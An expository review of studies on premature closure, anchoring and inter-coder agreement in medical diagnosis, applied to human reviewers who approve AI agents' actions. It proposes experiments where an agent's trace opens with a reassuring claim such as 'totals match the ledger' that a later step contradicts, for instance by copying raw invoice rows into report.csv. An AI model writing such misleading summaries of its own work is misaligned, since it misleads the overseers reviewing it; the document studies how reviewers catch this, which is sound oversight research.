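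The patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer timed each one. The researchers divided the time by the number of words to allow for differences in length. Two experts gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was correct, half a point if partly correct and 0 if wrong. They also marked wrong answers that named a disease suggested by the distracting finding.

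| | No distracting finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers matching the distracting finding | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, history | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, laboratory results | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

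The distracting finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared, and students named the disease it suggested more than twice as often. The researchers describe this as an increase of around 60%, but going from 0.13 to 0.33 is an increase of about 150%. Accuracy was lower when the finding came at the beginning than at the end, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Students read about 11% faster when the distracting finding came early, taking roughly 65 seconds instead of 74 for a 150-word case. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that the early finding led students to close prematurely. They also conclude that the result counts against competition as the explanation, because competition should have slowed students down.

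The physical examination screen is the best evidence for this. Its text was presumably the same with and without an early distracting finding, yet students read it 16% faster after one. The history screen is a less clean comparison because the early finding adds a sentence of easy prose there, and easy words take less time to read.

The evidence that only an early finding speeds people up is weaker. Average reading time with a late finding did not differ significantly from reading time with no finding, but it fell exactly halfway between the averages for an early finding and no finding. On the laboratory screen, people in the late condition read fastest, but none of the differences was significant. It is therefore unclear whether a late finding also makes people hurry.

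The researchers may have encouraged premature closure. They told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct". The students had no time limit and were also told not to sacrifice accuracy, but a student who skimmed after forming a first impression was doing roughly what the researchers had asked. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction could have amplified the effects.

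The cases were also very hard for these students, who scored only 0.27 even without a distracting finding. In all three conditions, most wrong answers named a disease other than the one the distracting finding suggested. Many students probably didn't know enough to make the diagnosis, and someone who can't interpret a laboratory result has little reason to spend time on it.

Al Essa and colleagues also concede that confirmation bias could make students read faster, if they went through the later screens only to verify what they already believed. They did not report whether the quick answers were the wrong ones. An early finding lowered both time and accuracy on average, which is consistent with students making errors because they spent less time, but doesn't establish it.

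### Norman's reply

Geoff Norman, who also led the 2024 review of fast and slow thinking in diagnosis, responded in the same journal with *The stories the data can tell* (2026). He called the experiment elegant but disputed what it shows. He argued that only the researchers knew which finding was a distraction. To the students, the lawyer's cancer surgery was one more piece of clinical information, and a rational diagnostician changes the probabilities in response to information.

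Norman asks readers to imagine giving the cases to a Bayesian system, which updates the probability of each diagnosis by the rules of probability. The distracting finding would raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis by the same amount whether it came early or late. Norman reports confirming this by using AI to model the cirrhosis case, but gives no figures.

The order in which the reader sees the evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose the reader starts with even odds between cancer and cirrhosis. A history of cancer is three times as likely in a patient whose cancer has returned as in one with cirrhosis, so it favours cancer by 3 to 1. The examination and blood tests favour cirrhosis by 6 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives the same result in either order.

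| | At the start | After the first evidence | After all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer history first | 1:1 | 3:1 for cancer | 2:1 for cirrhosis |
| Tests first | 1:1 | 6:1 for cirrhosis | 2:1 for cirrhosis |

Either way, cirrhosis is ahead by 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Without the cancer history, it would be ahead by 6 to 1, or 86%. The distracting finding rightly makes the reader less sure, but a reader who considers all the evidence still names the right disease.

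Someone who stops reading after the history, however, ends at 3 to 1 for cancer. Someone who reads the tests first and then stops has the right diagnosis at 6 to 1 and never reaches the distracting finding. Order therefore starts to matter when people stop early, because it determines whether stopping does harm.

The example also shows that rational updating can't explain the students' errors by itself, because a reader who gets the full 6 to 1 from the tests doesn't make them. But a student who knows little about liver disease may see only weak evidence in the same tests, say 2 to 1 for cirrhosis. That student reasons correctly from poor knowledge, ends at 3 to 2 for cancer, and answers cancer. Norman's reply therefore works best for students who knew too little, and Al Essa and colleagues themselves say that lack of knowledge is one basis for being susceptible to bias.

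With that addition, the reply explains why accuracy fell, why students so often named the disease that the finding suggested, and why the finding's timing made little difference to those errors. It does not explain why students read faster after an early finding, because Bayesian reasoning that takes in all the data gives no reason to speed up.

### Does order matter?

Norman treats the difference between an early and a late finding as small. In the student experiment, accuracy differed by 0.06, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% interval from about zero to 0.12. The result is therefore consistent with both an unimportant difference and one that would remove most of the accuracy students had with a late finding.

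An earlier study of more advanced doctors found a much larger effect of order. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) in Rotterdam diagnosed six simple and six complex cases. On the complex cases, their accuracy was 0.43 without a distracting finding, 0.36 with one near the end and 0.18 with one at the beginning. The difference between early and late distracting findings was highly significant, and the study found no harm from late ones.

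Norman's Bayesian system can't produce that result, because the early and late versions contained the same information. The residents either anchored on what they read first or gave too little attention to what came afterwards, and accuracy scores alone can't show which.

A stopping rule would reproduce the pattern. Suppose a doctor stops weighing evidence once one diagnosis is at least three times as likely as the other. In the example above, if the cancer history comes first, the odds reach 3 to 1 for the wrong disease and the doctor stops there. If the tests come first, the doctor stops at 6 to 1 for the right one. The history misleads the doctor only when it comes first, which is close to what happened with the residents.

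Such a rule may be rational, because reading takes time and a doctor with a full waiting room has to stop somewhere. If the odds are accurate, a doctor who always stops at 3 to 1 will be wrong up to a quarter of the time, which may be acceptable for a minor complaint but not for suspected cancer. The experiments also used only misleading details, whereas in ordinary practice a striking detail usually deserves some trust. They can therefore show how people go wrong when a detail misleads, but not whether relying on such details is a bad policy overall.

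### Slower readers with the same kind of cases

The competition hypothesis had more support in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility* (Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues, 2024). Sixty-eight internal medicine residents from two Dutch hospitals each diagnosed six cases, three of which had a distracting finding early on. The residents took longer over those three and were less confident in their answers. Whether they resisted the distraction depended mainly on knowing the findings that tell similar diseases apart, and was not explained by taking more time.

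This is the opposite of what happened with the students, although three of the same researchers (Mamede, Schmidt and Zwaan) worked on both experiments. In the student paper, Al Essa and colleagues cite the 2024 experiment for its result on knowledge but don't discuss the longer times. Cases with a distracting finding presumably had more text, which may account for part of the extra time, but the extra text doesn't obviously explain the drop in confidence.

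The simplest way to reconcile the two results is that some readers close early and others struggle with the conflict. A resident who knows what cirrhosis looks like will notice that the examination doesn't fit cancer and slow down, while a student who doesn't know will see no conflict to resolve. If so, whether average reading time rises or falls depends on how many readers of each kind there were.

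An eye-tracking experiment supports this. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 19 residents as they read 12 cases. Each case came with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was right in half the cases. The residents diagnosed the cases correctly 57% of the time when the provisional diagnosis was right and 20% when it was wrong.

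| Suggestion | Resident's final diagnosis | Cases | Total time | Time on findings that favour the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 69 s | 4.0 s |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 68 s | 3.9 s |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 86 s | 6.3 s |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 71 s | 3.9 s |

Residents who made a mistake after a wrong suggestion spent about as long on the case, and on the decisive findings, as residents who had received a right suggestion. Residents who overcame a wrong suggestion looked at the decisive findings about 60% longer. On this evidence, the error is failing to slow down when something doesn't fit, and comparing residents' reading speed with the normal speed would not detect it.

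There were only 22 corrected cases, and the differences in total time were less statistically clear than the differences in time spent on the decisive findings. Staal and colleagues also note that looking longer may have led residents to the right answer, or residents who knew the disease may have known where to look. They think the second explanation is more likely. If they are right, making a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge look at the decisive line for longer would achieve little.

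### Why a fast answer is not proof of closure

Another experiment by the same group shows that the speed of a single answer reveals little. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 to reach an incorrect one. The comparison is within each person, so the difference is not just a result of better doctors being faster. Easy cases are probably both quicker to diagnose and more often diagnosed correctly.

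The researchers tried to bias the residents by first showing them similar cases with a different diagnosis, but this failed overall. In the four cases where it seemed to have some effect, the 28 biased errors took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct answers, while other errors took 136. That comparison is exploratory and not statistically significant, but if it holds, the time taken would not distinguish a biased error from a correct answer.

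An early line may save reading time simply because it shows reviewers what to look for, and they may then find it sooner without checking less carefully.

Researchers can also count how many pieces of information people ask for before they decide. For *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave 248 family doctors in England short descriptions of patients with chest pain or constipation. Each doctor named a first diagnosis, rated their certainty from 0 to 10, and could then request up to seven more pieces of information, such as family history, one at a time. After each one, the doctor rated how well it supported the first diagnosis.

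Each extra point of certainty went with about 8% fewer requests, so a doctor at 8 asked for roughly 23% fewer items than a doctor at 5. More certain doctors also saw more support for their diagnosis in the items they requested, and changed their minds less often.

These doctors missed no evidence by stopping early, however, because the researchers had deliberately made every item neutral. Seeing support in neutral items is more worrying, and it is closer to confirmation bias than to premature closure. The experiment also can't show that certainty caused either behaviour, because the researchers didn't assign the doctors' levels of certainty. Some doctors may have been certain because they knew the condition well.

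### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists have a version of this problem even when their first finding is correct. After finding one abnormality in an image, they are more likely to miss a second that they would usually have found if it had been alone. This is traditionally called satisfaction of search, from the idea that the first find satisfies the radiologist, who then stops looking.

*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests of that idea, which gave mixed results. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed more when there was an extra abnormality but spent the same total time. A later study of CT scans, which show the body in many slices, also found no change in total time. But the readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an obvious planted nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, a shift that the total time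 did not show.

Hollingworth and colleagues then ran their own test. They asked 60 people without medical training to look for faint faces hidden in pictures of forests, with zero, one or two faces in each picture and a deadline that allowed about 30 seconds per picture. People found a hard-to-see face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when an easy one was also present. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one and 16.5 seconds if the hard face was alone.

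After finding an easy face, people kept looking for between 2.4 and 21.2 seconds. Those who looked longer found more of the hard faces (a correlation of 0.54), and their performance dropped less when an easy face was present. Search time was measured in pictures with one face and performance in pictures with two, so the link isn't just a by-product of using the same trials. In a smaller test, 18 radiologists found 69% of hard faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an easy one.

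Some of the early stopping made sense. In the first test, only a third of the pictures with an easy face also had a hard one, so participants who had found the easy face had less reason to keep looking than those who had found nothing. Participants also received a fixed payment, which favours finishing quickly. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the point at which people stop searching affects what they miss.

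### Is premature closure a bias?

Many researchers list premature closure among the cognitive biases. They think people generally tend to settle on an answer too soon, and that a misleading detail exposes this tendency rather than causing it. Norman describes this as the usual view and connects it with Daniel Kahneman's claim that such tendencies are built into human thinking and hard to train away.

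Al Essa and colleagues disagree, arguing that closure results from doctors' confidence in an early, mistaken hypothesis. They write that "the biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure". They think the underlying problem is limited knowledge, because in their other experiments doctors who knew the relevant diseases well were much less affected. Norman agrees that closure is a label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis rather than a cause of it.

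Their data support them more than their paper's title suggests. A distracting finding at the end of a case produced almost as many matching errors as one at the beginning, even though it left students little to skip. If closure accounts only for the gap between the two, it explains about 3 of the 20 percentage points that an early finding added to those errors, and about 6 of the 16 points of lost accuracy. By this estimate, most of the harm came from the misleading information itself. Closure's share would be larger if students also rushed the last screen after a late finding.

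But the forest experiment is hard to fit into this account. The first face was real, so it was not misleading, and the task needed no medical knowledge. People still stopped searching sooner after finding it, and some consistently stopped sooner than others and missed more. Stopping early therefore looks like a tendency of the person, at least within one session of one task.

The two views suggest different remedies. If misleading information and lack of knowledge cause the problem, a company should change what agents write at the top of their traces and choose reviewers who know the work. If people tend to stop at the first satisfactory answer, better information won't be enough, and the interface has to keep reviewers searching after their first find. Reviewers of agents probably face both problems. The agent's opening claim that "totals match the ledger" could mislead even a reviewer who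 reads on, and a reviewer who correctly spots a wrong date in a report may feel the check is done and miss the invoice rows.

The word "premature" causes some of the disagreement, because people often apply it only once they know that the answer was wrong. A definition that doesn't depend on the outcome would count stopping as premature if the unread evidence could still have changed the decision and was worth the time to check. In the cirrhosis example, a reader at 3 to 1 for cancer who hasn't seen the tests is stopping prematurely, even if the patient turns out to have cancer, because tests worth 6 to 1 could reverse the answer. A reader at 20 to 1 is not, since the same tests would leave cancer ahead.

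### Measuring closure in agent review

One proposal for adapting these methods to agents is to have reviewers read traces one step per screen, as the students read their cases, and then allow or deny the final action. Researchers would prepare three versions of each trace: one without a reassuring line, one with the line near the beginning, and one with it just before the approval prompt. The line could be "Checked: the report meets the user's restrictions."

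The line would be true in half the traces and contradicted by one later step in the other half, for example an entry showing that the agent copied raw invoice rows into report.csv. Each reviewer would see each trace once, in one of the three versions. Including good proposals would let the researchers calculate sensitivity and criterion as well as the unsafe approval rate.

The main measure would be seconds per word on the steps after the early line, compared with the same steps in the version without it. Total time would be a poor substitute, as the CT scans showed. Because the text is identical, word difficulty would not affect the comparison, and comparing each reviewer with their own normal speed accounts for large differences between people.

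| If reviewers mainly | Reading time on steps after an early reassuring line | Approval of bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| close prematurely | Shorter | Higher when the line comes early than when it comes late |
| weigh competing hypotheses | Longer, especially at the contradicting step | Higher with the line, with no clear prediction about its position |
| update rationally on everything they read | No change | Higher with the line, by the same amount in either position |

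The researchers should measure the time reviewers spend on the contradicting step separately. If reviewers behave like the residents in the eye-tracking experiment, those who catch the problem will spend longer on that step, while those who miss it will go through it at their normal speed. The researchers should also record whether reviewers open report.csv. They should count only checks that could change the decision, because it is sensible to skip the others.

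Reviewers would also need to know how reliable the reassuring line is, since it is reasonable to read faster after a trustworthy one. In some traces, the agent could write the line about its own work, and in others, the line could come from an independent program that had checked the file. Reviewers who speed up equally after both are responding to the reassurance and ignoring its reliability.

Such an experiment would need many reviewers and many traces, because the effect may be small. The 16% drop on the students' physical examination screen amounts to about 3 seconds on a 40-word step. Times from everyday use would be noisier, since a trace can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. An employer who used reading times to grade reviewers would mark down people who read quickly because they knew the work.

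## How biases are coded and whether coders agree

Approval rates and reading times can show that something on the screen influenced a group of reviewers, but not which bias, if any, affected a particular decision. To find that out, researchers code a record of someone's reasoning, such as a transcript or a written ruling, by labeling parts of it with biases like "anchoring". Claims about which biases are most common usually depend on this coding, so it matters whether two coders would choose the same labels.

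The evidence comes from studies of doctors, nursing students, surgeons, judges and software developers. The developers worked with AI assistants, but nobody in these studies was approving an agent's proposed actions, so any lesson for agent review is an inference.

### From a catalogue to a label

Coders first choose a list of biases to look for. Abdulmohdi (2026), in *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, looked for 12 biases in 23 final-year students as they cared for a manikin simulating a patient who was getting worse after an operation. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, started with 239 biases, most of them from a Wikipedia list. With a psychologist's help, they kept 90 and sorted them into 15 categories. Coders can find only the biases on their list, and a longer list gives them more chances to find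 one.

Next they define each bias by features that coders can look for in the material. Gao (2026), in *The debiasing paradox*, studied Chinese rulings on contracts that let investors sell their shares back if a company misses its targets. In 2019 China's highest court issued guidance on how judges should analyse these contracts. Gao counted a ruling as anchored on the guidance only if it cited the guidance, did not compare the facts of the case with the guidance's requirements, and considered no other legal approach. A ruling that cited the guidance and then applied it to the company's finances did not count as anchored.

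Coders also have to pick a unit, such as a statement, an action, a case or a whole ruling, and the choice changes the results. One developer in Zhou and colleagues' study kept copying the same piece of faulty code because she blamed the software environment for an error that came from a wrong file path. A coder who counts actions would record several biased acts, while one who counts decisions would record only one.

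At least two people label the same material without seeing each other's labels. The researchers calculate how much the labels agree before settling any differences by discussion or by asking a third person. If they calculated it afterwards, the result would hide how much the coders had originally disagreed.

Gao followed all these steps. Two coders practised on 65 rulings in three rounds, revised the manual after each round, and then worked separately, with a third researcher to settle disputes. Abdulmohdi coded everything alone, and a second person reviewed a random 20% of the coding. Zhou and colleagues discussed their labels until they agreed and reported no measure of agreement.

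### Three labels for one mistake

Catalogues often define the same term differently. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, coded videos of 25 newly qualified doctors in Australia treating simulated emergencies. Their definitions, paraphrased here, compare with Abdulmohdi's as follows.

| | Abdulmohdi | Prakash and colleagues |
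|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Relying too much on the first piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards | Fixing early on one feature and losing sight of the whole situation |
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it, and ceasing to gather evidence too early | Accepting a diagnosis too soon, without considering reasonable alternatives |
| Stopping at the first plausible answer | Ending the search for evidence once an answer seems plausible, even if it is incomplete | After making a diagnosis, not looking for other diagnoses, causes or complications |

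Suppose a reviewer reads "totals match the ledger" at the top of a trace and approves the email without opening report.csv. This single approval meets Abdulmohdi's definitions of all three biases, because the reviewer relied on the first thing they read, accepted a conclusion before verifying it, and stopped looking once the answer seemed plausible.

Prakash and colleagues' third definition is closer to satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist stops searching after a correct first find. The two studies' figures are far apart partly because they measure different behaviours. Abdulmohdi found the bias in 4 of 166 coded instances, and Prakash and colleagues found it in 90% of 70 sessions. The participants and methods also differed.

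Labels can overlap within a single study too. Several of Abdulmohdi's students ruled out a severe allergic reaction because the patient had no rash. Abdulmohdi coded this as representativeness, which means judging a diagnosis by how well the case matches the typical picture, but used one student's remark that there was no rash, "so she is not getting a reaction", as an example of premature closure. Another student kept questioning the choice of intravenous fluid while the patient's blood pressure fell. Abdulmohdi coded this as anchoring, although the behavior fits Prakash and colleagues' definition better than Abdulmohdi's own.

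Prakash and colleagues chose seven biases partly because their definitions overlapped little, but doctors who showed anchoring were still significantly more likely to show premature closure. Anchoring may lead to premature closure, but the assessors may also have scored one behaviour twice. On their questionnaire, they recorded anchoring when a doctor focused on one issue at the expense of the whole, and premature closure when a doctor did not consider a thorough range of diagnoses, and a doctor who does the first will usually do the second.

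### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by leaving the same episodes unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two coders each mark 20 of the same 100 episodes as premature closure, but only 8 of these are the same, they agree on 76 episodes. Chance would produce agreement on about 68, so kappa is 0.25.

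| | Second coder marks | Second coder does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| First coder marks | 8 | 12 |
| First coder does not mark | 12 | 68 |

They agree on 8 + 68 = 76 episodes, or 76%. If each had marked 20% at random, both would have marked 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and neither would have marked 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then:

(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

The coders agreed on 76% of all episodes, but on only a quarter of the 32 that either of them marked. Researchers set different minimums for kappa, with Prakash and colleagues requiring 0.6 and Gao 0.70.

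Kappa depends heavily on how common a label is. Suppose two coders review 100 episodes. If each marked 50 and they agreed on 76% of the episodes, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.52. If each marked only two, with no overlap, they would agree on 96% but kappa would be slightly below zero. Rarity may explain why Prakash and colleagues got a kappa of only 0.17 for overconfidence, since their two assessors never both identified it in the same session.

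Kappa is also an estimate with a margin of error. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval around the 0.25 in the example runs from about zero to 0.5. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take nearly 700 episodes.

### Labels that follow the outcome

Experienced doctors may be unable to recognise biases in a case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight written cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

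The physicians named an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after an error. Their agreement on whether a given bias was present ranged from a kappa of 0.000 to 0.044. In the 100-episode example, a kappa of 0.044 would mean that the two coders marked between four and five of the same episodes, compared with four by chance.

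Zwaan and colleagues recruited the physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were hardly novices. But the cases were ambiguous, which would lower anyone's agreement. The physicians also answered a web survey, whereas research coders usually practise together on shared examples. The result therefore casts more doubt on ordinary case reviews than on trained coding. A manager who asks colleagues which bias made a reviewer approve a harmful action is giving them much the same task as the physicians had.

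The physicians did not agree about which biases were present in the cases, though they should have if they had detected real ones. Suspecting more bias after an error could still be reasonable, because cases that end badly should contain more biases if biases cause errors.

Zwaan and colleagues attribute the doubling to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how easy it was to foresee. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes the same problem in research on medical mistakes, where reviewers usually know the correct diagnosis when they judge whether the doctor erred.

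In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) directly measured how knowing the outcome affects judgments of care. They gave 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners four descriptions of a patient's care and randomly varied whether each ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. For three of the cases, the table shows how many doctors rated the care as adequate.

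| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The care was identical across each row, so only the ending can explain the differences. Doctors who read that the patient with abdominal pain did badly also put the chance of such an outcome at 32%, while those who read no ending put it at 15%. The ending made no difference in the fourth case, a headache with excellent care. Knowing the outcome therefore seems to matter most when the care was open to criticism, as most decisions that a company would investigate probably are.

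These results bear on the claim that premature closure is the most common cause of diagnostic error. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports, using records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors to identify causes. It found cognitive factors in 74% of cases and system-related factors, such as poor communication, in 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

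Every case in the sample was an error, and the reviewers knew it. Graber and colleagues define premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Almost any doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis when the right one was a reasonable alternative meets that definition. Doctors who settled just as quickly on the right diagnosis would meet it too, but they were not in the sample, so the study can't show that closure makes errors more likely. Knowledge gaps may also be harder to find, because a medical record shows which tests a doctor didn't order but rarely what the doctor didn't know.

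High agreement between coders doesn't remove this problem. In *Cognition errors in the treatment course of patients with anastomotic failure*, Vogel and Vogel (2019) interviewed three surgeons about eight operations in which the surgeon removed part of the bowel and the join between the remaining ends later leaked. Four coders, medical students and doctors with no earlier part in the study, read the interviews using a list of definitions and examples. Each coder chose the most important cognitive error in each interview, or none.

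The four coders' agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two coders. Vogel and Vogel dropped one interview and found a cognitive error in all seven that remained. With four coders and seven interviews, there are only 28 labels. Two labels that differ from the other coders' would give an alpha of about 0.83, and two more in other interviews would lower it to about 0.67.

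The coders also knew that every operation had gone wrong, and they had been told to find the error that caused the harm. They could therefore agree on which bias fit best even if the surgeon's decision was reasonable at the time. Allowing only one label per interview hid any overlap between biases.

### Coding reasoning before the verdict

Researchers can reduce hindsight bias by recording people's reasoning as they work and including those who get the answer right. In *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* (2018), Surry, Torre and colleagues had 14 medical students, residents and senior doctors each answer 15 exam questions about patients. After every five questions, the participants explained aloud how they had reached their answers. Two of the three coders did not know each speaker's identity, experience or score.

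The coders found at least one bias or other weakness in all 64 wrong answers, but also in 98 of the 146 right ones. So 40% of the answers with a code were wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. Each additional type of cognitive bias in an answer multiplied the odds of error by about 1.7 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.4).

This is better evidence than a review of known errors, though the blinding was incomplete because the coders were practising physicians and could often have worked out from a transcript whether the chosen answer was right. They assigned the final codes together, in a group that included the colleague who had run the sessions and knew the participants, so there is no kappa to report. Signs of marked uncertainty or emotion predicted errors at least as well as the biases did, perhaps only because people who don't know the answer sound unsure.

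Some of the labels would be hard to defend. On a question about a patient on long-term steroids, one participant leaned towards starting a bone-protecting drug, which the coders labelled commission bias, a tendency to act. Another was reluctant to start the drug without confirming the diagnosis, which they labelled omission bias, a tendency not to act. If coders can label either choice a bias, the label shows which way a participant leaned but doesn't by itself show that their reasoning was faulty.

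In a nursing simulation, Abdulmohdi coded students' reasoning regardless of whether their decisions were right. The 23 students thought aloud during a 15-minute emergency and again while watching the video afterwards, and Abdulmohdi took notes on what they did. These sources gave 63, 51 and 52 coded instances respectively, 166 in total. All three cover the same 15 minutes, so a single lapse could be counted up to three times.

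| Bias | Instances | Share of the 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 40 | 24.1% |
| Order effect | 30 | 18.1% |
| Premature closure | 24 | 14.5% |
| Availability | 20 | 12.0% |
| Anchoring | 9 | 5.4% |
| Confirmation bias | 8 | 4.8% |

The remaining 35 instances fell under six other labels. "Order effect" here mostly meant departing from the standard sequence for examining an emergency patient, which starts with the airway and breathing. Other researchers would call that a procedural mistake. Availability means judging something likely because it comes to mind easily, and one instance was a student's suspicion that a patient who had just had surgery might be bleeding internally. Abdulmohdi concedes that this was a sensible first guess and says the codes mark reasoning that is vulnerable to bias, some of which may have been reasonable shortcuts.

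That is a fair way to read the 166 instances, but it means they are not a count of mistakes. Abdulmohdi wrote the catalogue, observed the students, led the discussions and did the coding. A second person reviewed a fifth of the material, but there is no agreement statistic, so another coder might have produced a quite different ranking. The sessions took place in 2015 and 2016.

The type of record also affected which biases appeared. Abdulmohdi found no omission bias in what students said during the emergency, but coded it five times from observing their actions and twice from what they said while watching the video afterwards. People can't easily mention something they have failed to notice, so a study of agent review that relied only on what reviewers said as they worked would probably miss such lapses.

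Prakash and colleagues' assessors found premature closure in 55 of the 70 sessions, and the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions had both. Treating every instance of premature closure as a diagnostic error would therefore be wrong most of the time. The labels were still informative, because anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis.

Such studies also can't be combined to estimate how common each bias is. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review of 20 studies, rates 12 of them as low in quality. It concludes that true prevalence can't be derived from the 20 studies because most of them looked for only a few biases.

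### Developers and judges

Zhou and colleagues studied seven students and seven professional developers, who each spent an hour on their own projects, thinking aloud and using assistants such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or writing a prompt, and coded 983 (48.8%) as biased. They coded 456 of the 808 actions that involved AI (56.4%) as biased, compared with 527 of the other 1,205 (43.7%).

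The paper's abstract gives 56.4% as the AI-related share of all biased actions, but by its own counts that share is 46.4%.

Several of these categories are too loosely defined for a label that covers half of everything people do. The most common one for AI-related actions was "instant gratification", which means preferring a quick result even if it causes problems later. In one example, a developer pasted in code that he was "not sure" would work, and it broke the page. But trying uncertain code is often sensible, because a developer can usually undo it. Another category, treating the AI as human, included saying "please" and "thank you" to it.

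The researchers measured harm only by whether developers later undid, redid or discarded an action. Developers reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and 29.0% of the unbiased ones, so the bias label barely predicted reversal. The category for sticking to a first idea was more predictive, with 43.4% of such actions reversed. Reversal is an incomplete measure, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because developers don't reverse a hidden bug that they accept and never find.

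The team also applied the ten categories from an earlier study of developers who worked without AI assistants. The share of biased actions was similar, at 47.1% in the new study and 45.7% in the earlier one. But the earlier developers reversed 80% of their biased actions and 31% of the others, compared with 27% and 23% in the new study. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether AI assistance changed the consequences of bias or the two teams applied the same labels differently.

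Gao's definition of anchoring is much stricter because a ruling has to meet all three conditions. By this definition, 61 of 128 Chinese rulings on share buy-backs after the 2019 guidance were anchored (47.7%), compared with 11 of 42 rulings on private loans (26.2%), where the law is more settled. Gao interprets this as evidence that judges rely more on the guidance when the law is unclear.

However, two of the three conditions concern things the judge did not write. A judge may compare the facts with the guidance, find nothing in dispute and leave the comparison out. Gao argues that a concise style might explain one omission but is unlikely to explain both. But the average reasoning section in the buy-back rulings had only 847 Chinese characters, about a page in English, which weakens this argument. Gao accepts that the coding identifies patterns in texts, not what judges thought.

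The study doesn't measure anchoring in American courts because its definition of anchoring refers to Chinese guidance that American judges have no reason to cite. Gao compared the two countries on other biases, using 63 American rulings on contracts that tie part of a company's sale price to its later results. Judges adopted one legal description of the contract at the start, without discussing others, in 42.2% of the Chinese rulings and 27.0% of the American ones. This gap may reflect length, since the American reasoning sections averaged 2,341 words and had much more room to discuss alternatives.

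Gao's agreement figures also conflict with each other. The two coders initially agreed on 84.4% of the anchoring codes, which for a yes-or-no label allows a kappa of at most about 0.70, but the reported kappa is 0.78. The figures for the other two biases have the same problem.

| Code | Initial agreement | Reported kappa | Highest possible kappa | Likely kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 84.4% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
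| Framing | 81.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Availability | 79.5% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The last two columns were calculated for this report, and the final one assumes that each coder used a label about as often as it appears in the final data. The two sets of figures may come from different stages of the work. Even the lower values are far above the agreement among Zwaan and colleagues' physicians, which suggests that written conditions and practice rounds help, though judging rulings and diagnoses are different tasks.

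### What a codebook for agent review would need

Software can record exactly what a reviewer of an agent's actions saw, opened and clicked, which gives researchers who code these decisions an advantage over those who study doctors. However, a click on "allow" doesn't show why the reviewer allowed the action. Asking reviewers to think aloud would reveal some of their reasoning, but Abdulmohdi notes that it can lengthen a task and may favour deliberate thinking, so reviewers might become more careful than usual.

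One answer is to define codes mainly by what reviewers do and to require several conditions at once, as Gao did. The codes below are an untested proposal.

| Code | What the record must show | Do not code if |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | The reviewer decided without opening an item that could have changed the decision | The item was hidden or took unreasonable effort to reach |
| Stopping after the first fault | The reviewer noted one fault, opened nothing further and missed another | The first fault was reason enough to reject |
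| Confirmation bias | The reviewer opened only items that could support the proposal, although items that could count against it were as easy to reach | The reviewer had no way to tell which items were which |
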